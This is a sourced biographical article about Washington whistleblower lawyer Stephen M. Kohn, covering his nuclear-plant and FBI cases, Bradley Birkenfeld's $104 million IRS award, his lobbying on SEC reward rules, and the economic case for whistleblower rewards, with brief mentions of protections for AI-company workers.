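# Stephen M. Kohn: The Career of a Whistleblower Lawyer, from Nuclear Plants to AI Companies

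## Education, the law firm and the National Whistleblower Center

Stephen M. Kohn is a Washington lawyer who has represented whistleblowers since 1984. His clients have included nuclear plant workers, FBI agents and bankers. One of the bankers, Bradley Birkenfeld, received a $104 million award from the US tax authorities for his disclosures about the Swiss bank UBS. Kohn and two partners founded the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto and the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit advocacy group.

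Tax and fraud cases are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI workers have little whistleblower law of their own. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. An AI worker who wants legal protection often has to show that the employer broke some older rule, such as one on what companies may tell investors. Kohn has worked with those older rules for four decades. In 2024 he filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers.

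### Training and early posts

Most published information about Kohn's life comes from the firm, the center or Kohn himself. An exception is *Revisiting John Silber, the Old Nemesis*, a Boston University article about the man who became the university's president in 1971. According to the article, Kohn was in the class of 1979, served as Student Union president in 1976–77 and was a founding editor of the *b.u. exposure*, a student newspaper that began as the union's newsletter and later investigated Silber's administration.

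The paper was less than a year old when Chernak withheld its university funds. In February 1977 he told The Harvard Crimson that its criticism of Silber was not the reason. The students disagreed. According to *Howard Zinn and the bu exposure*, a page on a website devoted to the historian, the administration demanded to read each issue before publication. Zinn, the paper's faculty adviser, refused, and the university banned the paper from campus. The students could still hand out copies because the campus is in the middle of a city, but the administration forbade student governments to fund the paper and denied it meeting rooms. When the student government voted to fund it anyway, the administration vetoed the grant.

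The paper and the Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts sued, claiming a violation of the First Amendment right to free speech. Boston University dates the suit to 1977 and reports that it was settled out of court for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided the case. Silber later said it was a lie that he had made things hard for the student press. Speaking about a different student paper, he argued that the university risked lawsuits over whatever it paid to publish. The Zinn page leans toward the students' side, and its photographs and captions came from Kohn and David Colapinto, another staff member. Colapinto became one of Kohn's two law partners, and Zinn served on the center's board.

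Kohn earned a master's degree in political science from Brown University in 1981 and a law degree from Northeastern University in 1984. Northeastern's law school alumni magazine lists him in the class of 1984. The source for the Brown degree is Kohn himself, in *Stephen M. Kohn*, a profile published by his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, and in a footnote to his 2015 Senate testimony. The firm is also the source for his membership of the District of Columbia bar, though court decisions from 1991 onward name him as counsel.

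His first jobs are harder to check. According to *Stephen M. Kohn*, a speaker's profile from the Environmental Law Institute, he worked as a law student for A. Leon Higginbotham Jr., a federal appeals judge, and then directed a whistleblower clinic at the Antioch School of Law in Washington from 1984 to 1988. Students in a law school clinic handle real cases under a lawyer's supervision, and Kohn supervised 10 to 15 of them, according to his entry in the lawyer directory Oyez. In the same years he was director of corporate litigation at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that has defended whistleblowers since the 1970s. Nothing contradicts these accounts. But the institute's profile shares whole phrases with the firm's, including the claim that Kohn is the world's most published author on whistleblower protection, so it probably repeats what he supplied and does little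 to confirm it.

The firm's profile also needs some care on honors. It opens by claiming that the *National Law Journal* rated Kohn one of the country's 50 top plaintiffs' lawyers, but the title of the September 2014 *Journal* article it cites further down refers to 50 leading *firms*.

### Why nuclear plants came first

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbade nearly all private employers in the United States to punish workers who reported dangers on the job. In the 1980s, most industries had no whistleblower law of their own, but the nuclear industry did. Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act barred nuclear employers from punishing workers who raised safety concerns, and workers who were punished anyway could complain to the Secretary of Labor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had the power to act on what workers reported. This made the industry a natural place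 to start a whistleblower practice, and Kohn's first book, published in 1985, was a litigation manual for environmental and nuclear cases. Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower law succeeds when lawmakers tailor it to an industry. Section 210 is an early example of such a law, and AI workers still have no federal equivalent.

The case that launched the firm came from Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant then under construction in Texas. Joseph Macktal, an electrician there, had accused the contractor Brown & Root of retaliating against him. In 1987 he settled for $15,000 in damages and $20,000 in lawyers' fees, according to the Administrative Review Board's *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (1998). He then hired Kohn's firm to undo the agreement, which restricted what he could tell regulators.

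Independent records document this work well. The Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991) lists Kohn as Macktal's lawyer, opposite the Labor Department and the large firm Winston & Strawn. As Dade explains in a law review note, the federal appeals court held that the Secretary of Labor could accept a whistleblower's settlement whole, reject it, or modify it with the parties' input. The review board's October 1998 decision lists all three of the firm's partners. By then the dispute was twelve years old, and the board was still ruling on attorney's fees.

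### The firm and the center

Kohn, his brother Michael Kohn and Colapinto founded both the law firm and the center. Michael Kohn had also worked at the Government Accountability Project, as its director of legal ethics, and Colapinto had earned his law degree at Antioch in 1987. At the center, Michael Kohn is president, Colapinto is general counsel and Stephen Kohn chairs the board. The founding date of 1988 comes from the founders. National Whistleblower Center's *Mission & History* adds that they created the center to tell the public about the whistleblowers at Comanche Peak. The earliest outside record of the center is its tax-exempt ruling, which Granted AI's *National Whistleblower Center*, a summary of tax data, dates to 1992. The two dates are compatible, since a group can start work before it obtains that status.

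The firm has about eight lawyers and represents individual clients, while the National Whistleblower Center educates the public and lobbies for stronger laws. In October 2026 the center was campaigning for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers or violations, and against delays in the SEC's reward program. The firm does free legal work for the center, and Whistleblower Network News' *NWC Supporters Directory* lists it among the law firms that make significant contributions of this kind.

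The center's sources of funding have changed considerably. In 2008 Kohn complained to a reporter that few foundations would support whistleblower groups. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Raising Money Is Challenge for Whistle-Blower Groups* (2008), the center had raised its entire $300,000 budget from individuals the year before, helped by an e-mail list that grew from 300 names to 5,000. The center still describes itself as "dependent on public support", but its recent accounts fit that description badly. Grantable's *National Whistleblower Center*, a compilation of tax filings, lists its largest funder as the Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation, which gave it $1.2 million between 2020 and 2024. ProPublica's *Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation* lists Stephen Kohn, Michael Kohn and David Colapinto as that foundation's three officers, all unpaid.

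Set against the revenue figures in ProPublica's *National Whistleblower Center*, the foundation's grants make up a growing share of the center's income.

| Year | Center's revenue | Grant from the partners' foundation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,173,389 | $225,000 | 19% |
| 2021 | $882,505 | $250,000 | 28% |
| 2022 | $139,268 | $70,000 | 50% |
| 2023 | $424,914 | $300,000 | 71% |
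| 2024 | $439,947 | $355,300 | 81% |

The grants rose, but income from all other sources fell by more, from about $948,000 in 2020 to about $85,000 in 2024. The foundation cannot make up the difference for long at its 2024 rate of spending. It has relied on a few large gifts, the biggest of them $2.9 million in 2018, and according to Grantable's *The Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation*, it ended 2024 with $631,000 after spending $454,000 that year. Of that spending, $65,000 went to a fund for Whistleblower Network News, which is a reason not to treat that outlet's coverage of Kohn as independent.

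National Whistleblower Center's *Stephen M. Kohn* describes Kohn's chairmanship as pro bono. ProPublica's data from the filings support this, showing no compensation for him in any year from 2013 to 2024, first as co-president, then as executive director and, since 2019, as chairman. In 2024 the only officer with a salary was the executive director, Siri Turner, who was paid $160,000. Two of the unpaid directors that year, Jane Turner and Frederic Whitehurst, are former FBI employees whom Kohn had represented.

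### Protection and reward

American whistleblower law comes in two kinds, and Kohn's career has moved from one to the other. The nuclear cases fell under *retaliation protection*, which forbids an employer to punish a whistleblower and provides remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. The worker files a complaint and has to show that the report led to the punishment. Kohn told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that, under the laws the Labor Department administers, an administrative law judge hears the case, a review board in Washington can reconsider it, and the loser can then go to a federal appeals court. These laws also allow compensation for harm beyond lost wages and cover workers who complained only inside the company.

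Retaliation protection is weak because it helps whistleblowers only after they have been harmed, often long after. Kohn (2015), in *Whistleblower Retaliation at the FBI*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee about Jane Turner, who filed her complaint under the FBI's separate system in 2002. She won eleven years later, when she was past the bureau's mandatory retirement age and could not return to her career.

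*Reward laws* pay a whistleblower a share of the money that the government collects because of the report. The oldest of these laws still in heavy use is the False Claims Act, aimed at fraud against the government. It allows a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the recovery. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, created an SEC program in which the whistleblower only reports and the agency brings the case. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Debevoise, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the information is original, timely and credible and leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million.

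In a hypothetical case, an engineer learns that her publicly traded company has told investors that a product passed safety tests it had failed. She reports this to the SEC in confidence. If she wants to withhold her name even from the agency, she must file through a lawyer, and she must still identify herself before any payment. The SEC investigates for two years, and the company pays a $20 million penalty. The agency publishes a notice of the result, and she has 90 days to apply for an award. Her award can range from $2 million to $6 million. If the SEC sets it at 20 percent, she receives $4 million. At the same percentage, she would have received $1 million if the company had gone bankrupt after paying only $5 million of the penalty. She would have received nothing if the sanctions had totaled only $900,000.

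Few reports lead to an award, and the amounts vary with the politics of enforcement. Debevoise reports that the SEC's awards fell steeply to a total of $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and suggests that closer scrutiny of claims is one reason.

Whistleblowers usually pay a lawyer in such a case by *contingency fee*. The lawyer charges nothing upfront, takes an agreed percentage of any award, and absorbs the loss if there is none. A third is common, which on the engineer's $4 million would be about $1.33 million, leaving her $2.67 million before tax. The arrangement lets people hire a specialist when they have just lost a salary or fear losing one, but it also gives lawyers a reason to choose clients by the size of the likely penalty. Although the center does not pay Kohn, the arrangement gives him a stake in the laws it campaigns for, because his firm handles claims under the same reward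 programs.

An AI company employee who can show that the company misled its investors may have a reward claim that a lawyer will take for a percentage. An employee who believes a model is dangerous, but knows of no false statement or broken rule, cannot claim a reward because there is no penalty to share. That person needs protection against being fired, which existing law provides unevenly. Debevoise notes that dismissed workers can sue under state statutes in California and New York.

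## The Birkenfeld award and other major cases

Kohn's best-known result, Birkenfeld's $104 million award, came in tax law, a field in which Kohn was not an expert. Birkenfeld, an American who worked for UBS in Geneva, reported the bank to the US government in 2007 and then went to prison for his part in its scheme. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid him the award in September 2012.

### What Birkenfeld did and what he reported

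Under an agreement with the IRS, UBS had to report the income of American clients who held US securities. Prosecutors charged that the bank's staff evaded this duty by moving clients' assets into accounts in the names of sham companies. According to the Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the charges also alleged that Swiss bankers made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 alone to discuss clients' accounts.

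Birkenfeld joined UBS in 2001. He helped clients set up the companies, gave them credit cards to reach the hidden cash and once smuggled diamonds for a client in a toothpaste tube, as Hamilton reported in *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million*. His reasons for turning against the bank are disputed. Birkenfeld said an internal memo had shown him that practices his superiors promoted were illegal in the United States. Prosecutors said he had learned of an IRS raid on the home of his client Igor Olenicoff, a California property developer, five days before he first raised concerns in June 2005. The agents had seized documents that incriminated Birkenfeld. Triedman (2012), in *Long Delay for $104M IRS Whistle-Blower Payment*, gives both accounts and finds his motive unclear.

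Birkenfeld resigned in October 2005. The next year he consulted David Schertler, a former prosecutor in private practice, who asked the Justice Department to give Birkenfeld immunity but failed to get it. Birkenfeld went ahead without it, and in June 2007 he gave a prosecutor and a Treasury agent a large set of internal UBS messages. That October he met Dan Reeves, who recalls the meeting in *On Bradley Birkenfeld's $104 Million Whistleblower Award* (2012). Reeves later filed sworn declarations supporting an IRS summons for the names of UBS's American clients.

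Prosecutors concluded that Birkenfeld had withheld what he knew about Olenicoff. Agents arrested him at Boston's airport in May 2008, and in June he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In August 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months, 10 months more than prosecutors had recommended, and he served about 31. Yet at the sentencing, prosecutor Kevin Downing said he doubted the government would have discovered the fraud without Birkenfeld, according to ProgramBusiness' *Whistleblower Gets 104 Million in Tax Evasion Case*.

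UBS had already settled in February 2009, admitting its part in the scheme and agreeing to pay $780 million. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the bank met the terms. UBS surrendered some client names at once and others later. Hamilton gives the number of names as 4,450, while Kocieniewski (2012), in *Whistle-Blower Awarded $104 Million by I.R.S*, puts it above 4,500. Thousands of other Americans with secret accounts then came forward under a tax amnesty, which brought in more than $5 billion.

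### Three years of argument with the IRS

Accounts differ on when Kohn took the case. ABA Journal's *Law Firm Seeks 12.5 Percent Share of Ex-Banker Birkenfeld's $104M IRS Whistleblower* reports that Birkenfeld fired Schertler's firm in 2008 and retained Kohn's. Triedman, who interviewed Kohn, dates Kohn's first meeting with Birkenfeld to September 2009, when Birkenfeld was at his brother's home in Boston waiting to go to prison. The later date is better supported, because Kohn's firm filed a new claim with the IRS that fall and Farhi, in *Stephen Kohn wins another whistleblower case, this one for Bradley Birkenfeld*, reports that Kohn spent three years on it. Birkenfeld may well have fired Schertler's firm in 2008 and hired Kohn's a year later.

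Kohn brought in Dean Zerbe, a tax lawyer who had worked for Senator Charles Grassley and had helped draft the law Birkenfeld was relying on, which Congress passed in December 2006. According to the IRS's *FY 2012 Report to Congress on the Use of Section 7623*, the law generally requires the agency to pay a whistleblower whose information substantially contributes to a collection, if more than $2 million is in dispute. The award is 15 to 30 percent of the "collected proceeds", and the IRS sets it only after collecting the money. Unlike whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, tax whistleblowers cannot bring a case themselves.

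By law, the IRS can reduce the award of a whistleblower who "planned and initiated" the tax evasion, and it must deny an award to anyone convicted for that role. Birkenfeld's claim therefore depended on whether he had planned the UBS scheme or was only one of the bankers who carried it out. The IRS's internal manual was much stricter than the statute. Under it, officials were to consider disqualifying anyone who knew, or should have known, that the conduct would lead to a tax violation, which would have excluded nearly every insider.

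Zerbe answered that the phrase came from the False Claims Act, where courts had already interpreted it. He, Kohn and David Colapinto spent about 18 months sending the IRS evidence that Birkenfeld's disclosures had produced the money and that the law did not exclude him.

In June 2012 the center wrote to the IRS commissioner demanding a change to the manual, and Kohn told a deputy commissioner that he would sue if the agency did not follow the law. Kohn was running the center at the time, so the nonprofit's policy letter also helped his firm's paying client. That same month Grassley blocked two Treasury nominees over the program's delays. On August 6 the IRS made Birkenfeld a nonnegotiable offer of $104 million. Much of this history comes from Kohn and Zerbe, since the IRS declined to comment on it to Triedman.

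### How $104 million fits the formula

Awards are 15 to 30 percent of collected proceeds, so an award of $104 million implies proceeds of between $347 million and $693 million. UBS's full payment of $780 million is too large to have been the base, because $104 million is only 13 percent of it. Zerbe said that the award was 26 percent of $400 million. The settlement, the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009), divides the $780 million into $400 million for withholding tax, clients' unpaid taxes, interest and penalties, and $380 million of surrendered profits, of which $200 million went to the SEC.

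| Possible base | Lowest award (15%) | Highest award (30%) | $104 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax part of the settlement, $400 million | $60 million | $120 million | 26% |
| Whole UBS payment, $780 million | $117 million | $234 million | 13% |
| Amnesty collections, $5 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion | 2% |

Kohn and Zerbe told Triedman they did not know how the IRS had reached the number. Asking for the documents behind it would have canceled the offer. Zerbe's 26 percent is therefore the lawyers' figure. But it fits the sum exactly, and the IRS was by then choosing awards from a set of fixed percentages. In a later case that the two lawyers announced, ThinkAdvisor (2018) reported an award of $13.6 million on $52.6 million collected, which is also 26 percent.

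The choice of which money to count reduced Birkenfeld's award more than the choice of percentage did. He had hoped for billions, which he could have received only if the award had included a share of the amnesty money. Zerbe said in 2012 that some of that money was not eligible and that Birkenfeld had other claims pending.

### Why the IRS paid a convicted participant

The IRS does not normally confirm awards, but Birkenfeld signed a waiver. His lawyers then released a summary of the agency's reasons, which ABA Journal's *Ex-Banker Birkenfeld Gets $104M for UBS Case Cooperation* quotes. The IRS already knew of tax problems involving secret Swiss accounts, but it described his information as "exceptional in both its breadth and depth" and as the basis for its unprecedented action against UBS.

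Some federal officials had urged the IRS to pay Birkenfeld nothing. Kocieniewski reported that they cited a rule allowing the agency to deny awards to informants who broke the law or withheld information, and that prosecutors said Birkenfeld had done both. He had also earned his living for years from the fraud he exposed.

Kohn replied that the government needs bankers to inform on banks, and that prosecuting the first important one had frightened off the rest. He told Democracy Now! that the prosecution had a "devastating impact" on the reward program. Submissions fell by a third from 2009 to 2011, but the effect of the conviction alone is hard to measure. The program had paid only two small awards in its first five years under the new law, and Kocieniewski connects the 2011 decline with the program's delays. Kohn's legal argument was stronger, because Congress had excluded convicted planners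 from awards but not everyone who took part.

The Dodd-Frank Act is stricter, barring the SEC from paying anyone convicted of a crime related to the enforcement action, whether or not that person planned the scheme. The Insider's *Would $104 Million IRS Whistleblower Get Stiffed Under Dodd-Frank?* (2012), a post by white-collar defense lawyers, raised the question eight days after the award became public. On the statute's wording, Birkenfeld would have received nothing for the $200 million that UBS paid to the SEC. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto claims that Congress incorporated the "landmark decision" in Birkenfeld's favor into Dodd-Frank. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bar, and Congress passed the act in July 2010, two years before the award.

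### The claim by Birkenfeld's first lawyers

Schertler's firm, Schertler & Onorato, wanted 12.5 percent of the award, or $13 million, under a retainer letter of October 2007. Kohn's firm answered that a second letter, signed after Birkenfeld's arrest in 2008 and providing for a $50,000 advance, had replaced the first. The firms also disagreed about who had registered Birkenfeld as a whistleblower. Kohn said that Schertler never filed the IRS's claim form. Schertler said his firm had followed the whistleblower office's own instructions, and Triedman reports that Birkenfeld's lawyers gave the form to a government agent in June 2007. According to Kohn, the IRS never entered that claim in its files.

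Before the award, a federal judge had sent the dispute to arbitration by the District of Columbia Bar and ordered Kohn's firm to hold the disputed share in trust. The Global Legal Post's *Law firm demands slice of whistleblower reward* reported that the arbitrator had yet to rule, and in November 2012 the $13 million was still in escrow. Neither side appears to have announced the outcome. Kohn has not disclosed his own fee. He told Farhi that it was "not a standard contingency fee", so his side may not have taken the common third, which would have been about $35 million.

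### Cases against the federal government

Well before Birkenfeld, Kohn represented federal employees who criticized their own agencies. *Sanjour v. EPA* is legally the most important of these cases because it produced a constitutional ruling. William Sanjour and Hugh Kaufman worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and had given speeches against its policies since the 1970s. A 1991 rule barred EPA employees from accepting travel expenses from private groups for talks about their work unless the agency approved the talk as official. The two had to turn down an invitation from an environmental group in North Carolina, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *EPA rule silencing critical employees struck down*.

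The question was whether this difference in treatment violated the First Amendment. Kohn and Colapinto represented the plaintiffs in *Sanjour v. U.S. E.P.A.* (1992). They lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and again before three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1995 the full court reversed, with four judges dissenting, because the government had not shown that its interests justified the burden on speech. The court left open whether the rule could still apply to senior executives. *Ethics Guidance*, a government memo to agency ethics officials, explained what the decision had struck down and described the decision as wrong.

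Frederic Whitehurst's case produced money and documents but no ruling. Whitehurst, a chemist who analyzed explosives at the FBI laboratory, accused colleagues of testifying beyond their expertise and presenting conclusions they could not support. The FBI suspended him with pay for a year. He argued that the suspension was retaliation and that the government had spread damaging information about him in violation of the Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies may disclose about individuals.

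With Kohn as his lawyer, Whitehurst settled the retaliation claim in February 1998 for annuities worth $1.166 million and resigned. A month later the Justice Department paid another $300,000 to settle the privacy claim and agreed to speed the release of 180,000 pages of laboratory reports, as the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. to Pay Settlement to FBI Whistle-Blower Whitehurst* reported. In return he agreed not to file freedom-of-information requests with the FBI for three years, according to a statement by the Department of Justice (1998).

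Kohn called the first settlement vindication. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reached a more mixed conclusion in 1997: "Most of Whitehurst's allegations were not substantiated; some important ones were." The office also found serious problems that he had not raised and recommended changes to the laboratory's practices.

Linda Tripp also brought a privacy claim. Tripp, a Defense Department employee, had secretly taped Monica Lewinsky, the White House intern, talking about her affair with President Bill Clinton. Tripp sued the government for releasing information from her personnel records to the press, including a teenage arrest for shoplifting, and said the leak was punishment for exposing the affair. Farhi, who calls her Kohn's most famous client, reports that she received $595,000 in a 2003 settlement. Maryland had charged her with a crime over the tapes but dropped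 the case in 2000.

### Howard Wilkinson and Danske Bank

Howard Wilkinson, a British employee of Denmark's Danske Bank, warned his superiors in 2013 about suspicious customers at its Estonian branch. About €200 billion passed through the branch's nonresident accounts, according to *Danske Bank Estonia* (Pycraft, 2026). Wilkinson had wanted to remain anonymous, but an Estonian newspaper named him in 2018. That November he told European Union lawmakers that the exposure was a "gross abuse of human rights", partly because whistleblowers risk never working again (Insurance Journal, 2018).

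In the American criminal case, prosecutors accused Danske of deceiving US banks about its controls in Estonia in order to move dollars through them. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the SEC. Two months later the SEC set up a $178.6 million fund for investors. Kohn represents Wilkinson, but Whistleblower Network News, which the partners' foundation helps to fund, said at the time that nobody had received a whistleblower award in the case.

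No award to Wilkinson has become public since. In November 2026, a page on the Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto website still listed him under "$2 Billion Recovered", the amount Danske agreed to pay the authorities. The same page labels another case "$158 Million Award", so the firm does use the word "award" when a client has been paid. However, the SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities confidential, and a claim could be pending or already decided.

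### Awards to confidential clients

Birkenfeld's award is the only one of the firm's very large tax awards that outsiders can confirm. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Tax Whistleblower Wins* also lists awards of $135 million and $98 million, the second for exposing 387 taxpayers with illegal offshore accounts. It names neither client, and an IRS spokesperson told Thomson Reuters that the agency "does not announce specific whistleblower awards". For the same reasons, outsiders cannot confirm the $158 million award or smaller ones that Kohn and Zerbe announced themselves, such as the $13.6 million award of 2018 and the $16.8 million award that Barnabi reported in *IRS whistleblower awarded $16.8 million in tax evasion scheme*.

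One award to anonymous clients can be traced because the clients went to court. A husband and wife had helped the government build a case against a Swiss bank, which paid $20 million in restitution for taxes and another $54 million in criminal fines and forfeitures. The IRS gave them a share of only the $20 million, arguing that criminal fines go to a fund for crime victims and are not money the IRS collects. The Tax Court rejected that argument in 2016.

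The Justice Department dropped its appeal, which left the couple with about $12.9 million on top of almost $4.5 million, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *DOJ Withdraws Appeal of Tax Court Decision Including Criminal Fines*. Kohn and Colapinto were among the couple's lawyers. Congress wrote the broader definition into law in 2018. That year, fines, forfeitures and similar payments made up $810 million of the $1.44 billion in proceeds that the IRS reported for the program.

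Kohn's reputation rests partly on the confidential awards. A biography published by the World Justice Project credits Kohn, the founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, with the largest rewards ever paid under the IRS, SEC and Justice Department programs. It also calls Birkenfeld's the largest tax reward, although the firm's own list includes a larger one of $135 million.

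## Books, legislation and the argument for paying whistleblowers

Kohn has written eight books on whistleblower law since 1985. Like his cases, they have shifted in emphasis from protecting whistleblowers to paying them. The first, *Protecting Environmental and Nuclear Whistleblowers* (1985), was a litigation manual, and he published four more legal guides by 2004. With *The Whistleblower's Handbook* (2011), he began writing for workers themselves. He updated it as *The New Whistleblower's Handbook* (2017) and followed it with *Rules for Whistleblowers* (2023). He has also written about political prisoners in *Jailed for Peace* (1986) and *American Political Prisoners* (1994).

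The 2017 handbook gives its advice as a series of rules. Readers should find the strongest federal or state law that covers them, gather the proof they will need to win, and not trust a company hotline blindly. The warning about hotlines comes from decades of court rulings. Kohn cited one case to the SEC in the National Whistleblowers Center's *Comments and Legal Guidance Concerning Proposed Rule 240.21F-8* (2011). A compliance manager had told his company's chief compliance officer that the company was falsely billing the government for about $200 million a year. The court held that the company could fire him, because he had not filed a fraud claim with the government.

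*The Rules for Whistleblowers* (Kohn, 2023) is organized differently from the two earlier handbooks. Each rule deals with a different crime or industry, and an online law library accompanies the text. The handbooks' subtitles described them as guides to "doing what's right and protecting yourself". The new subtitle drops "protecting yourself", and Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto advertises the book as a guide to "getting rewarded for doing what's right".

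Kohn's claim to have written the first legal treatise on whistleblowing rests on the 1985 manual. The support for it comes from biographical notes by Kohn or his firm, which number his books inconsistently. The note to his 2017 ProMarket essay, *Does Whistleblowing Work*, calls that year's handbook his eighth book on the subject, while the firm calls the 2023 book his eighth. Kohn was more careful about a 1986 article in the *Antioch Law Journal*, which he described to the SEC as "one of the first-ever" to argue for protecting workers who complain only inside the company. The manual covered only nuclear and environmental law, so it may have been the first practice guide to part of the field, but nobody independent of Kohn appears to have confirmed the larger claim that it was the first legal treatise on whistleblowing.

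### Kohn's part in the legislation

According to the firm, Kohn "helped draft" the Dodd-Frank Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a law on money laundering. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, to tighten the rules for public companies. In *Impact of Qui Tam Laws on Internal Compliance*, a 2010 report to the SEC, the National Whistleblowers Center made the narrower claim that it helped draft the anti-retaliation provisions of Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley so that they would protect employees who reported inside their companies. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect such employees, but that does not show who wrote the language.

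In its 2010 account, the center does not claim to have drafted Dodd-Frank's reward program. *The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, an article in a Harvard law journal, credits the idea to Pamela Bucy Pierson, a law professor at the University of Alabama, and says the 2006 tax whistleblower law was the model for the award levels and the appeals process. Kohn's own 2017 essay gives much of the credit to a 2008 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who had recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud.

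Kohn's work on the SEC's rules is much better documented. After Dodd-Frank passed, the SEC had to decide how the program would operate. The firm lists seven presentations that Kohn made to the agency between August 2010 and March 2011, including one to each of the five commissioners. The SEC's public file confirms at least two of these meetings. The National Whistleblower Center's *Agenda for Meeting with Commissioner Aguilar* (2011) lists Kohn and Dean Zerbe, his co-counsel in the Birkenfeld case. They also brought Donna Boehme, a former compliance chief at BP, to the meeting with Commissioner Elisse Walter.

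Companies wanted the SEC to make employees report internally before they could claim a reward. Kohn called their argument "simply a smoke and mirrors game", according to Whistleblower Network News' *NWC Report Proves that Qui Tam Statutes Have "No Negative Impact"*. The center argued that employees should be free to choose whether to report internally first, and that their choice should not affect their award. The rules the SEC adopted in May 2011 gave the center part of what it had asked for.

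| What the center proposed | Result |
|---|---|
| No duty to report inside the company first | Adopted |
| The choice of where to report never affects the award | Rejected: internal reporting can raise the award |
| An internal complaint counts as a filing with the SEC | Partly adopted: employees who go to the SEC within 120 days keep their earlier date |
| Protection from retaliation for purely internal reports | Adopted, but in 2018 the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report to the SEC |

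The rules also bar companies from requiring employees to report only internally, as *What Corporate Managers Should Know About the SEC Whistleblower Rules* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) explained. The SEC's files show that Kohn lobbied actively on the rules, but not that he wrote any part of the statute.

### Do rewards discourage internal reporting?

The center's main evidence against the companies was its December 2010 report. Its staff searched a legal database for federal trial court decisions since January 2007 that involved the False Claims Act's ban on retaliation. They found 128 cases and dropped 21 that were irrelevant or did not show how the employee had reported. In 96 of the remaining 107 cases, or 89.7 percent, the employee had first gone to a supervisor or the compliance department. The other 11 employees had gone straight to the government. Five of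 the 107 employees worked in compliance, and only one of those five had bypassed the company.

The center concluded that rewards have "no impact whatsoever" on internal reporting. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, called the analysis circular because people suing for retaliation would have had to allege some internal report or similar step. Kohn replied that most courts refused to protect employees who had complained only internally, so the sample, if anything, understated how many people did so.

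Kohn's reply corrects the Chamber on the law but does not resolve a problem with the sample. An employer can punish only a whistleblower it knows about, and it is more likely to know about someone who complained to a manager. Employees who filed in secret and kept their jobs would not appear in these cases. The study also has no comparison group of employees without access to rewards, so it cannot measure the effect of rewards. It does show that many people who later sued for a share of the money had first raised their concerns with their employers.

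A second study gives the center some support. The *New England Journal of Medicine* reported in 2010 that 18 of 22 insiders in drug company fraud cases first tried to fix the problem internally. The center's report said the other four were outsiders with no internal channel, and inferred that every whistleblower who could report internally had done so. But the journal's sentence, which Kohn quoted to the SEC three months later, describes all 22 as insiders.

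### The economic case for large awards

Kohn has argued for rewards on practical grounds since at least 2017, when Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Experts* (2017) quoted his warning that corruption will flourish if the detection of white-collar crime relies on "nice people having high moral values". In *Why Whistleblowing Works*, Kohn (2024) explains this using the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their potential gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a fraud would earn a company $10 million and the penalty is $50 million, a 10 percent chance of detection makes the expected penalty $5 million, so the fraud is profitable. If giving the company's staff a reason to report it raises that chance to 30 percent, the expected penalty becomes $15 million and the fraud is no longer profitable.

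Potential whistleblowers make a similar calculation, and they have a lot to lose. In the 2008 study by Dyck and colleagues, which covered reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004, 82 percent of the employee whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In a passage Kohn quotes, the economists found that monetary incentives helped to overcome this deterrent "without the negative side effects often attributed to them".

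He opposes caps on awards for the same reason. In June 2018 the SEC proposed to reduce awards in its largest cases. As Kohn described the plan in ProMarket's *Should Whistleblower Reward Laws Be Capped* (2020), a whistleblower would presumptively receive the minimum of 10 percent when sanctions exceeded $300 million. An executive might expect to lose $15 million in future pay by reporting a fraud, and see a 20 percent chance that the report will lead to $400 million in collected sanctions. A 30 percent award would be worth $24 million to her on average, which is more than she would lose, but a 10 percent award would be worth only $8 million. A junior employee with $2 million to lose would still gain on average with the smaller award. The cap would therefore mainly discourage senior people, who tend to know the most about a large fraud.

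The Chamber of Commerce supported the cap, and Kohn counted more than 100,000 public comments against it. Kohn (2018), *The Problem With SEC's Plan To Cap Whistleblower Awards*, pointed out that the SEC had paid only three awards above $30 million in eight years. A cap would therefore have cost very few whistleblowers money, so his argument depends on large awards also influencing people who will never receive one. Kohn's side has since prevailed on the rule. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency now presumes a 30 percent award when the maximum would be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the claimant. In larger cases, it cannot use the dollar amount as a reason to lower the percentage.

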